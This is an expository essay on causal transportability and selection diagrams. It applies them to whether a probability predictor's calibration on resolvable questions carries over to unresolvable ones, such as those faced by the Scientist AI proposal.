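# Transportability theory and selection diagrams: carrying calibration from checkable to uncheckable questions

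## What does it mean to carry calibration from one set of questions to another?

Transportability theory is a branch of causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data. It addresses a common problem in which researchers have a finding from one population, the source, and want to draw a conclusion about another, the target, where they cannot repeat the study. For example, a drug tested in one city may have a different effect in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a license to transfer causal effects from experiments to a population that researchers can only observe. Their main tool is the selection diagram, a causal graph that marks where the two populations may differ.

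Anyone who relies on a predictor can face the same situation. Suppose a computer model has assigned probabilities to thousands of statements about elections, rainfall and company earnings, and those probabilities closely matched how often the statements turned out to be true. Its owner now wants to know whether a negotiator ever meant to keep a promise, what started an outbreak that left no samples behind, or whether an abandoned plan would have killed people. These questions are uncheckable: they have true answers, but no one will be able to record them. A question is checkable (forecasters say "resolvable") if its answer becomes known, so that a prediction can be scored. The checkable questions are the source, the uncheckable ones are the target, and the finding to carry across is the model's good record.

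### A record and the questions behind it

The record in question is one of calibration. A predictor receives some evidence, E, and states a probability, its score F, that a statement is true. Let Y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The predictor is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are true:

$$P(Y=1 \mid F=p) = p \quad \text{for every score } p \text{ that it uses.}$$

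The left-hand side, as a function of p, is the calibration curve. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) plots this curve for a weather forecaster, with the forecast probability of rain on one axis and the proportion of rainy days on the other. A well-calibrated forecaster's curve is the diagonal.

If a predictor gives 100 statements a probability of 0.7 and 70 of them turn out true, it is calibrated at that score. If only 55 turn out true, it is overconfident, and a sensible user would treat its 0.7 as closer to 0.55. But 100 statements give only a rough estimate of calibration. Even for a perfectly calibrated predictor, the number of true statements would fall between 61 and 79 about 95% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent.

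Calibration does not require much knowledge. Dawid points out that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated. But calibration provides a safe basis for acting on a probability. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes one unit of annoyance and being caught in the rain without it causes three. If the forecasts are calibrated, carrying the umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 0.25 gives the least total annoyance of all such threshold policies. The same reasoning applies to a rule that blocks an action when its probability of harm exceeds some limit, so the limit will be wrong if the probabilities are miscalibrated.

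Höltgen also defines calibration relative to a set of events. Predictions are calibrated for a set when their sum equals the number of events in the set that occur. Calibration at each separate score is the special case in which each set contains the events given the same prediction. Suppose that 50 of the hundred statements above concern the weather, of which 45 are true, and the other 50 concern court verdicts, of which 25 are true. The predictor is calibrated on the full hundred, but its predictions are much too low for the weather and much too high for the verdicts.

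*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. These patients are a small fraction of the data, so their miscalibration barely affects the overall error. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced one remedy, multicalibration, which requires calibration on many subsets of the population at once. But checking calibration on a subset requires known answers within it, and a subset made up of uncheckable questions has none.

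Calibration is easiest to carry from checked questions to unchecked ones when the checked questions are a random sample from a population that includes both. Höltgen considers a large population of predictions whose average calibration error is 0.2. At most about 0.4 percent of all possible samples of 500 would show an error below 0.05, so a good record on a large sample is rarely due to chance. The argument applies to new questions only if one can regard them as coming from the same population and has reason to think the sample is unbiased.

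People select test questions for being checkable, so these questions are not a random sample of all questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a screening prompt whose main criterion is whether a question can be clearly and unambiguously resolved. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) takes its questions from prediction markets, with detailed criteria for settling them. Its prompt tells the models that if they are 70 percent confident, they should be right about 70 percent of the time "on similar questions". Nearly all of the difficulty is in deciding which questions count as similar. Calibration commonly degrades under distribution shift, a change in the kind of cases a model is given, according to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026).

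Probability theory offers only a limited way around the problem. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must expect to be calibrated in the long run, and on almost any selection of days. The theorem requires that each day's outcome become known before the next forecast, and that whoever selects the test days choose each one before seeing its outcome. Without the second condition, one could pick only the dry days and bring the proportion of rain to zero, whatever the forecasts had been. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without feedback about outcomes, a forecaster expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events (one whose order makes no difference to the forecaster's probabilities) if and only if the forecaster regards the events as independent.

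Uncheckable questions give no feedback, and independence is implausible for them. A model that judges a thousand people's motives probably relies on one general picture of how people behave, and if that picture is wrong, many of the judgments will be wrong together. In any case, both results concern what a forecaster should expect of its own forecasts, not whether those forecasts are calibrated.

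### The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI, an AI safety proposal for a system meant to explain the world from observations without pursuing goals in it, depends heavily on probabilities of this kind. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and the research organization LawZero is now working on it. Its central component is a non-agentic Predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. The training data separate facts from claims. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but a dataset can safely record that Ptolemy wrote that it does (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*). The truth of the claim is a latent variable, which the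 Predictor has to infer because no record states it. The Predictor can answer a query directly or, as *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes, by averaging over latent statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting distribution and the data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) count statements about agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and write that one can generally do no better than infer their probability.

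The Predictor is also meant to be a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates the probability of harm from releasing it and from withholding it, and it withholds the answer if the difference is too large. Only the result of the choice it makes can be observed, so when it withholds an answer, nobody can check the estimated probability of harm from releasing it, even though the decision depended on that estimate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information for the posterior to assess the relevant hazards correctly. A good record of forecasting rain in Montreal would be evidence only about forecasts of rain and similar questions, unless there is a reason to extend it to others.

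### Causal models, with a late train

Such a reason has to come from how the two sets of questions arise, that is, from what makes a statement true or false and what produces the evidence about it. Causal models describe these processes, and a commuter's morning is a simple enough example to introduce them.

A structural causal model lists some variables and gives each an equation that determines its value from other variables and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Let Z be whether it snows, X whether the commuter's train runs late, and Y whether she gets to work late. Pearl and Bareinboim use a model of this form as their basic illustration, without the commuter:

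$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \qquad x = f_X(z, u_X), \qquad y = f_Y(x, u_Y).$$

The u terms stand for everything else, such as air pressure, signal faults and a forgotten alarm clock. Here they are independent of one another. Together with a probability distribution over the u terms, the equations determine the probability of every possible morning.

The model's causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation, so the graph here is snow → late train → late arrival. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than including one. Omitting the arrow from snow to late arrival assumes that snow delays the commuter only through the train. If she also has to walk half a mile on an icy pavement, the graph is wrong.

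Each equation represents a mechanism, the process that sets one variable given its direct causes. The theory assumes that a mechanism stays the same unless something intervenes on it, and that one mechanism can change without changing the others. If the railway buys snowplows, $f_X$ changes because snow now delays fewer trains, but $f_Y$, which describes how a late train affects the commuter's arrival, stays the same. Comparisons between populations depend on this assumption, since two cities may share one mechanism and differ in another.

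An intervention forces a variable to take a particular value, as when a dispatcher holds a train in the station for reasons unrelated to the weather. Pearl and Bareinboim write this as $do(X = x_0)$, which means replacing the equation for X with the constant $x_0$ and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Observing a value and setting it support different conclusions. A passenger who sees that the train is late has some evidence of snow, but the dispatcher learns nothing about snow from a delay he caused himself. The guardrail's question, what would follow if the system released an answer, is about an intervention.

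D-separation is a rule for using the graph to determine which variables are independent given a third set, called the conditioning set. The rule considers every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The conditioning set blocks a path if it contains a node with an arrow pointing out of it along that path. In the commuter's case, once she knows that the train was late, learning that it snowed doesn't help her predict her arrival any better. Conditioning on a common cause also blocks a path. If snow also closes schools, then school closures and late trains are associated over the winter, but not among snowy days alone. When the set blocks every path, the two variables are independent given that set in any model with this graph, whatever its equations and numerical values.

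The rule is reversed for a collider, a variable on the path with two arrows pointing into it. A path through a collider is blocked unless we condition on the collider or one of its descendants. Late arrival is a collider if the commuter can be late either because of the train or because she overslept. In an invented example of 100 working days, the train is late on 20 days and she oversleeps on 10. Either is enough to make her late, and because the two are independent, they coincide on 2 days.

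| | Overslept | Did not oversleep | Share overslept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train late | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Train on time | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Late arrivals with a late train | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Late arrivals with a punctual train | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Over all 100 days, whether the train was delayed is unrelated to whether she overslept. Among the 28 days on which she arrived late, the two are strongly related, because if the train didn't make her late, she must have overslept. Conditioning on the common effect, her lateness, removes the 72 days on which neither cause was present, and the two causes are unrelated only when those days are included. Looking only at the days on which her manager sent an irritated email would produce a similar pattern, because the emails follow from late arrivals.

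A diary she kept only on late days would therefore show a strong connection between trains and sleep that does not exist. A file of answered questions is also a selected sample. If both the evidence on a question and its true answer affect whether anyone records the answer, the file can show a relation between evidence and truth that does not hold among the questions left out.

### Threats and licenses

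Researchers have long called the general problem external validity. Pearl and Bareinboim cite Campbell and Stanley, who asked in 1963 which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalizes to. Manski defined the term more narrowly in 2007, saying that an experiment has external validity if the outcomes of its treatment group have the same distribution as those an actual program would produce.

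Pearl and Bareinboim complain that most of the literature on applying a study's results to another setting consists of threats, meaning explanations of what may go wrong when someone ignores the differences between the two. They found few licensing assumptions, the formal conditions under which applying the results would be valid. They think this is partly because citing a threat looks prudent, while stating an assumption looks like endorsing it, and the more explicit the assumption is, the more easily critics can think of ways for it to fail. Researchers therefore prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Threats are also easier to express, since plain English and a few familiar anecdotes are enough, whereas a licensing assumption needs a formal language that can describe exactly how two populations differ.

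Threats to carrying calibration across are easy to list. Evidence about motives is thinner than evidence about elections, people lie about their intentions, and question writers prefer tidy events. All of this may be true, and it still does not tell the owner of a predictor whether to believe a particular 0.7. A license would have to say what must hold for the number to keep its meaning. With an asterisk for the target population, the condition is

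$$P^*(Y=1 \mid F=p) = P(Y=1 \mid F=p)$$

for every score p that the predictor gives to uncheckable questions. Taken on its own, this merely restates what the owner hopes for. The calibration curve is also a statistical relation and not the effect of an intervention, so it calls for a simpler kind of transport than the one Pearl and Bareinboim mainly study. The useful step is to derive the equation from assumptions about particular mechanisms, which a critic can then dispute one at a time, and a selection diagram is a way of writing those assumptions down.

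## How does a selection diagram decide whether a finding can be transported?

To draw a selection diagram, an analyst starts with one causal graph that fits both populations, goes through its variables one at a time, and asks whether the mechanism behind each might differ between source and target. Wherever it might, the analyst adds a selection node, S, with an arrow into that variable. In the definition that Pearl and Bareinboim give, the source and the target each have a structural causal model, M and M*, and both models have the same graph G. The diagram contains every arrow in G, plus an arrow $S_i \to V_i$ for each variable $V_i$ where there might be a discrepancy of either kind:

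$$f_i \neq f_i^* \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(U_i) \neq P^*(U_i).$$

A selection node can therefore mean that a variable's direct causes affect it differently in the two places, or that its unexplained background factors have a different distribution. Suppose the commuter with the late train moves to a city that has snowier winters and a railway with snowplows. Her diagram has selection nodes pointing into snow and into the late train. It has none pointing into late arrival, so she is assuming that a late train makes her late for work just as often in the new city as in the old one. If her new office opens an hour later, that assumption is false and the diagram is missing a selection node.

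The analyst makes assumptions by leaving out selection nodes. Omitting a node means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both populations, while adding one means only that the mechanism may differ. The analyst may miss a valid conclusion by including an unnecessary node, but can reach a false one by omitting a node that was needed. If every variable has a selection node, the analyst has no reason to think that the populations share any mechanism, and nothing learned in the source population helps with the target.

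A selection node works as a switch. Setting it to the value $s^*$ turns the source into the target, so that

$$P^*(v \mid do(x)) = P(v \mid do(x), s^*).$$

This notation lets us compare two populations by checking for independence in one graph. If d-separation shows that the outcome is independent of S given certain variables, then the distribution of the outcome given those variables is the same in both populations.

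The method needs a graph that fits both populations. The equations can differ in any way, as long as each variable has the same direct causes in both. Pearl and Bareinboim can relax this requirement somewhat, but not for populations in which causation runs in opposite directions. They acknowledge that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is more demanding than knowing the causal graph of either. Despite their name, selection nodes represent differences that arise in nature. Pearl and Bareinboim leave differences in how researchers picked their samples to the literature on selection bias.

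### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the method with three examples. In each, researchers have run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where they can only collect observational data. They have measured the treatment X, the outcome Y, and a variable Z whose distribution differs between the cities. How they should handle that difference depends on what Z is.

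Let Z be age. Older people seek treatment more often and respond to it differently, so age has arrows into both X and Y. The cities differ in their age distributions, so S points into age. The average effect in New York follows in three steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)) \\
&= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).
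\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the population by age. The second uses the fact that taking a drug does not change anyone's age. The third replaces New York's age-specific effects with those from Los Angeles, and this is the step that needs the diagram. A trial sets X by randomization, so the analyst deletes all arrows into X. The only remaining path from S to the outcome Y is S → age → Y, and conditioning on age blocks it.

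The last line is a transport formula. Its first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and its second from New York's population records. In an invented example, the drug in the trial causes a rash in 20% of young people and 50% of old people, and nothing else causes the rash. Los Angeles is 70% young, so the overall effect there is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. New York is 40% young, so the effect there would be 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38.

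Demographers have reweighted rates like this for about a century and call it standardization. The calculation assumes, but does not justify, that the age-specific effects are the same in both cities. The diagram represents this assumption by having no selection node pointing to Y.

Now let Z be language skill, and suppose that neither study measured age. Skill affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it is associated with both because older people tend to have more of it. Suppose also that the two cities have the same age distribution and that New Yorkers simply acquire the skill earlier. S now points into skill, and the path from S to the outcome is S → skill ← age → Y. Skill is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked as long as nobody conditions on skill. The transport formula is simply

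$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x)).$$

Reweighting by skill would be a mistake here. New Yorkers with advanced skill are younger on average than Angelenos with the same skill level, and the drug's effect depends on age. The skill-specific effects therefore differ between the cities even though the overall effect is the same.

We can reuse the invented numbers to show this. Suppose that in Los Angeles all young people have basic language skill and all old people have advanced skill. New York is also 70% young, but three in seven of its young people have advanced skill, as do all of its old people. People with advanced skill then make up 60% of New York. Half of them are young and half are old, and the drug would give the rash to 35% of them.

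| Measured group | Share of Los Angeles | Rash in the Los Angeles trial | Share of New York | Rash in New York if the groups are young and old | Rash in New York if the groups are basic and advanced skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, or basic skill | 70% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Old, or advanced skill | 30% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| Whole city | 100% | 29% | 100% | 38% | 29% |

If the drug is not yet on sale in New York, the researchers can fill in only the shares and the trial results. These are identical in the two cases, but the right answer is 38% in one and 29% in the other. A larger sample would not help, because the only numbers that differ describe what would happen if New Yorkers took the drug. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that every distribution of X, Y and Z that fits the skill graph also fits the age graph, and conclude that transportability is a causal notion,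 not a statistical one. To choose between the two answers, someone has to know what Z is and why it differs.

Neither formula works if New York's population really is older, nobody measured age, and skill is only a rough guide to it. S then points into age, and knowing a person's skill does not block the path from S through age to the outcome.

In the third example, Z is a biomarker on the causal path from treatment to outcome, such as cholesterol level in a trial of a drug against heart disease. The drug affects heart disease partly through cholesterol and partly in other ways, and hidden factors affect both who takes the drug and who falls ill. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the source and target are the same place at different times. The trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell cholesterol-reducing products, and people's cholesterol then responds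 differently to the drug. S points into cholesterol, and the derivation is

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x).
\end{aligned}
$$

Conditioning on cholesterol blocks the path from S to heart disease, so the trial's cholesterol-specific results carry over to the new population. The other term, the drug's effect on cholesterol, comes from observing that population. Since no hidden factor affects both taking the drug and cholesterol, the cholesterol levels of people who chose to take the drug show what it would do to anyone's cholesterol.

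Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people on the drug have a 10% risk of a heart attack if their cholesterol is low and 30% if it is high. In the trial, half of the treated patients had low cholesterol, so their overall risk was 20%. Later, 80% of the people who take the drug have low cholesterol, so the transported risk is 14%. Using the share of the whole population with low cholesterol, say 60%, would give 18%, which is wrong because most of that population is not taking the drug.

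This result assumes that the diagram has no confounding arc between the drug and cholesterol, or between cholesterol and heart disease. If health-conscious people both take the drug and eat less fat, then cholesterol among drug-takers no longer reflects only the drug's effect. And if some hidden factor affects both cholesterol and heart disease, cholesterol becomes a collider, and conditioning on it opens a path from S to the outcome.

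### The general criterion

Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables T *S-admissible* if, together with the treatment, it makes the outcome independent of the selection nodes once all arrows into the treatment have been deleted:

$$(Y \perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid T, X) \quad \text{in } D_{\overline{X}}.$$

Here D is the selection diagram, and the bar over X marks the deletion. Age is S-admissible in the first example. In the language example the empty set is S-admissible, so no adjustment is necessary. Researchers can always use the reweighting formula from the age example when they have measured an S-admissible set and the treatment does not affect any variable in it.

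A selection node that points only into the treatment makes no difference to a causal effect. In the rash example, the drug's absence from New York pharmacies is represented by such a node, but the trial's randomization has already removed whatever normally determines who takes the drug.

Transportability has two simple cases. A relation is *directly transportable* if it is the same in both populations, as with the overall effect in the language example. Manski's definition of external validity covers only this case, so it excludes results that must be adjusted using information from the target. A relation is *trivially transportable* if researchers can compute it from observations of the target alone. If X affects Y, nothing confounds them and S points into Y, then the effect in New York is $P^*(y \mid x)$, so the Los Angeles trial is unnecessary. In the biomarker formula, the first factor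 is directly transportable and the second is trivially transportable.

For more complicated diagrams, the analyst can use the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. One rule lets the analyst add or drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome given everything else in the expression. Another lets the analyst swap setting a variable for observing it, or the reverse, when the variable is associated with the outcome only through its effects. The third lets the analyst add or drop an intervention that has no effect on the outcome. Each rule applies when the diagram passes an exact d-separation test.

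The criterion for transport is that the rules of do-calculus can turn $P(y \mid do(x), s)$ into an expression in which S appears only in terms without a do-operator. Terms without S describe the source, where researchers can run experiments. Terms with S but no do-operator describe the target, where researchers can make observations. Only a term with both would require an experiment in the target. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), a keynote lecture, contrasts transport, which only requires separating the do-operator from S, with ordinary causal inference from observational data, which aims to eliminate the operator altogether.

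The resulting formula also shows what researchers need to measure. Pearl and Bareinboim work through a diagram with two selection nodes and seven variables, and their formula leaves out two of the variables. In the target, researchers need only the distribution of one variable and the relation between two others.

Failing to find a formula by hand does not prove that none exists, since another sequence of steps might produce one. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give an algorithm that splits the effect into smaller pieces and tries to obtain each one directly from the source or from observations of the target. They prove that the algorithm is complete for effects of the form $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. If it fails, it returns the part of the diagram that makes transport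 impossible. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics*, explain that after a failure, the analyst cannot obtain an answer without stronger assumptions. However, the algorithm is complete only relative to the diagram it is given, and it cannot detect errors in the diagram that would make the formula wrong.

The smallest diagram that rules out transport has a treatment X that affects Y, a hidden common cause U of both, and a selection node pointing into Y. Bareinboim and Pearl prove the impossibility by constructing two models that fit this diagram and agree on everything researchers could measure. In both models U is a fair coin and X equals U. The outcome is

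$$
\text{Model 1: } Y = (X \oplus U) \oplus S, \qquad \text{Model 2: } Y = S \lor (X \oplus U),
$$

where ⊕ means "one or the other but not both" and ∨ means "at least one". S is 0 in Los Angeles and 1 in New York.

| Share of people with Y = 1 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, observed | 0 | 0 |
| Los Angeles, in a trial | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| New York, observed | 1 | 1 |
| New York, if everyone had the treatment | 1/2 | 1 |

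A transport formula uses only the first three rows, which are the same for both models. It would have to return 1/2 for one model and 1 for the other from identical inputs, so no such formula can exist. A selection node that points to a variable earlier on the causal path, rather than to the outcome, can also rule out a transport formula if hidden common causes link that variable with the treatment.

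### Relations without an intervention

The examples so far concern the effects of interventions, but a calibration curve is a statistical relation. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, discussed how the analysis could guide the transfer of knowledge in learning without experiments and reduce the need to repeat measurements. Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, developed the first sound and complete procedure for statistical relations, meaning that every formula it returns is correct and it finds one whenever one exists.

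Some problems are easier without an intervention, because there is no do-operator to separate from S. But without randomization, the arrows into X stay in the graph, so a selection node pointing into X may matter. Suppose that, in the rash example, people with sensitive skin are more likely both to ask for the drug and to get the rash. If doctors in New York prescribe the drug more freely than those in Los Angeles once it is on sale there, its users in New York will include more people with ordinary skin. The freer prescribing doesn't change the effect of giving the drug to everyone, but it lowers the share of users who get the rash. In the graph, X is a collider between S and sensitive skin, and looking only at users means conditioning on X.

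If New York recorded rashes among users, researchers could count them and would not need transport. The difficult case is when the target provides no outcomes, as with uncheckable questions. The requirements for transporting the calibration curve then depend on where the score enters the diagram, which the trial examples do not cover.

Most of these theorems also treat the data as independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Symmetries and Causality* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) recovers the standard transport results from a more general theory that also applies to data such as time series, where one observation depends on another. The paper does not deal with selection bias or cases that the source data never cover.

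### The dispute over effect heterogeneity

Many epidemiologists state the same conditions using potential outcomes instead of graphs. Let $Y^a$ be the outcome a person would have under treatment a. A result transports if, among people with the same measured characteristics V, the distribution of $Y^a$ is the same in both populations for every a. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2016) shows that this is equivalent to S-admissibility when V consists of characteristics measured before treatment. *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) also requires support overlap, meaning that every combination of characteristics that occurs in the target must also occur among people in the source who received the treatment.

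Mehrotra and colleagues also show that an S-admissible set can include more than a researcher needs. Their example is applying the results of a Finnish trial of a program to prevent cognitive decline to the United States. High blood pressure and a gene variant both affect the risk of decline and differ in frequency between the countries, so according to the diagram, a researcher must adjust for both. But in their equations, only blood pressure changes how much the program helps, so adjusting for it is enough to predict the difference in risk between people with and without the program. Leaving out the gene requires knowing how the two causes combine, which a selection diagram does not show.

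Huitfeldt and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. They study effect heterogeneity, the variation in a treatment's effect between groups. Doctors usually carry over a measure of effect size from one group to another, such as the risk ratio, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. For example, the risk ratio for codeine's side effects may differ between Norway and Japan because the two countries have different variants of a gene involved in metabolizing the drug. If the ratio is the same among people with the same variant, researchers need to account for only that gene. The stronger condition behind selection diagrams requires them to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the countries, including causes that have nothing to do with codeine.

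Huitfeldt and colleagues illustrate the drawback with homeopathy. Suppose a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on cardiovascular disease, and researchers want to extend this result to another population. The populations probably differ in unmeasured causes of cardiovascular disease, so an approach based on the full distribution of outcomes gives no prediction, even though few people would expect homeopathy to have an effect in the new population. Huitfeldt and colleagues think the stronger condition is plausible mainly when researchers fully understand how the sample was drawn.

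The homeopathy example is less damaging than it looks, because someone who believes that homeopathy cannot affect the disease in either population can remove the arrow from treatment to outcome. The do-calculus then gives $P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P^*(y)$, so the predicted disease rate under homeopathy is the rate already observed in the target population. This prediction depends on the belief about the mechanism. A null trial result supports that belief but does not justify removing the arrow on its own, since a treatment that helps some patients and harms others can have an average effect of zero.

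The objection is stronger when the treatment clearly has an effect. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, answer it with an example borrowed from Huitfeldt. Los Angeles runs a trial of Russian roulette in which 17.5% of the players die, compared with 1% of the people who do not play. In New York, where the game is forbidden, 5% die over the same period. The task is to predict the death rate if everyone in New York had to play. A simple diagram has an arrow from the game to death and a selection node pointing into death, because the cities differ in mortality. Under this diagram the trial result cannot be transported to New York, although most people would feel able to make a good estimate.

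Cinelli and Pearl draw the mechanism in more detail. Death has two separate causes, poor health (H) and a bullet in the wrong chamber (B), and either is enough:

$$Y = H \lor (X \land B),$$

where ∧ means "and". The selection node now points only into health. The missing node on B is the assumption that revolvers in both cities have the same number of chambers. It follows from the equation that anyone who would die without playing would also die if they played, and that everyone else depends only on the bullet. The probability that the game kills someone who would otherwise survive is therefore the same in both cities, and the trial reveals it:

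$$\frac{0.175 - 0.01}{1 - 0.01} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

In New York, 5% would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the remaining 95%, for a total death rate of 20.8%. Carrying over the ratio of survival rates, 5/6, gives this figure, but carrying over the risk ratio would predict 87.5%. The choice of effect measure therefore matters, and *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (Huitfeldt, 2019) makes the same point.

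If the analyst drops the assumption that the game never saves anyone but keeps the invariance assumption, the answer becomes a range from 16.8% to 20.8%.

Cinelli and Pearl also apply the method to real trials of vitamin A for children in Indonesia. In Aceh, about 1.1% of untreated children died, compared with 4.6% in West Java. Using the Aceh trial and West Java's untreated death rate, and assuming that vitamin A kills no one, they predicted that 3.3% of treated children in West Java would die. The actual figure was 3.2%, which is encouraging, though the 95% interval around the prediction was wide, from 2.5% to 4.4%. They also show that the method could fail if some children die of causes that vitamin A cannot affect, because the invariance no longer follows. They advise caution where measles and diarrhea are not the main causes of death.

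Pearl (2019), in a blog post also titled *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, objected to the suggestion that selection diagrams might be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Pearl called the diagrams indispensable for thinking about heterogeneity once the analyst adds the right functional constraints, which are restrictions on how causes combine to produce an outcome. But Cinelli and Pearl agree with Huitfeldt that a standard diagram does not justify the roulette prediction, and Huitfeldt had already proposed the invariance they derive. Pearl and Bareinboim had also written in 2014 that assumptions about the form of the equations could justify more transfers than their theorems do. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to write down the extra knowledge. Writing it in a diagram lets readers see and challenge the assumption about revolvers,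 while someone who simply carries over a survival ratio may never notice making it.

Even with this kind of knowledge, predictions need data from the target. The roulette prediction uses New York's 5% death rate, and the vitamin A prediction uses the death rate among untreated children in West Java, but we have no such baseline for uncheckable questions.

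## What has to stay the same for calibration to transfer?

The owner of a predictor can run it on the evidence for uncheckable questions and record its scores, so only the answers are missing. To transport the calibration curve, the owner has to combine this evidence and these scores with truth rates from the checkable questions.

### A transport formula for the calibration curve

Pearl and Bareinboim do not work out this case, but we can repeat the steps of their age example with evidence in the place of age. The derivation and the two worked examples after it are illustrations, not published results. Let $e$ stand for a particular body of evidence. Then

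$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(Y=1 \mid F=p) &= \sum_e P^*(Y=1 \mid e, F=p)\, P^*(e \mid F=p) \\
&= \sum_e P^*(Y=1 \mid e)\, P^*(e \mid F=p) \\
&= \sum_e P(Y=1 \mid e)\, P^*(e \mid F=p).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the questions with score p by their evidence. The second stops conditioning the truth rate on the score, because F is a function of E and adds no information once the evidence is known. Only the third line, which replaces the target's truth rates with the source's, needs assumptions about the two populations.

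One assumption is that Y is independent of S given E, which means that statements backed by the same evidence are equally likely to be true whether or not anyone can check them. This would fail if people lie more readily when nobody can catch them, since a denial would then be weaker evidence on an uncheckable question. Whether a given diagram implies the independence depends partly on whether the evidence is a cause or an effect of the truth.

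The other assumption is support overlap, which means that any body of evidence that gets score p among the uncheckable questions must also occur among the answered ones. If no answered question ever rested on the private diary of a head of state, we have no data on how often answers based on such diaries are true.

The formula does not require a good predictor, and it would give the correct curve for the target even if the scores were badly miscalibrated on both sets of questions.

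Reusing the old curve without reweighting relies on a different and normally much stronger condition, that Y is independent of S given the score. A score compresses evidence into one number, and questions with the same score can rest on very different evidence. If S points into the evidence, conditioning on the evidence can block the path from S to Y, but conditioning on the score does not, because the score is only a descendant of the evidence. The old curve may still be right if changes in the mix of evidence happen to cancel out, but the diagram gives no reason to expect this.

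Changing how often the predictor uses each score doesn't change the calibration curve, as long as the mix of evidence behind each score stays the same. For example, the predictor may well give more scores near 0.5 on uncheckable questions than on checkable ones, which would make it less informative about the uncheckable questions without changing the curve.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved a closely related result for covariate shift, where the frequencies of a model's inputs change but the probability of each outcome given the input does not. In this case, the calibration curve stays the same if and only if, at every score, the average of P(Y=1 | input) is the same in source and target, even if the inputs otherwise differ.

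They give an example in which the input is a single number x, the score is $1 - x^2/4$, and the true probability is $1 - |x|/2$. In the source, x is usually a little below zero, and in the target it is usually a little above. Inputs of 1 and −1 both score 0.75 and both have a true probability of 0.5, so it doesn't matter that one is more common in the source and the other in the target. At a score of 0.75, the predictor is overconfident by 0.25 in both populations. Calibration error can therefore transfer too, and an owner who knew the curve was stable could correct for it.

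### Two kinds of evidence behind one score

Most mixtures are not so convenient. Suppose that a model gives a score of 0.7 to some statements backed by documents and to some backed only by testimony. Of those backed by documents, 80% are true, and of those backed by testimony, 60%. If the checkable questions with this score are half of each kind, the truth rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.70,$$

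and the model looks perfectly calibrated. Uncheckable questions leave fewer documents behind. If only one in ten of those that score 0.7 has documents, the truth rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.62.$$

Documents and testimony are as reliable as before, and the model has not changed. The original 0.70 was an average over a particular mix of evidence. Sorting the same checkable questions by type of evidence would have revealed the problem, whereas a larger sample would only have made the estimate of that average more precise.

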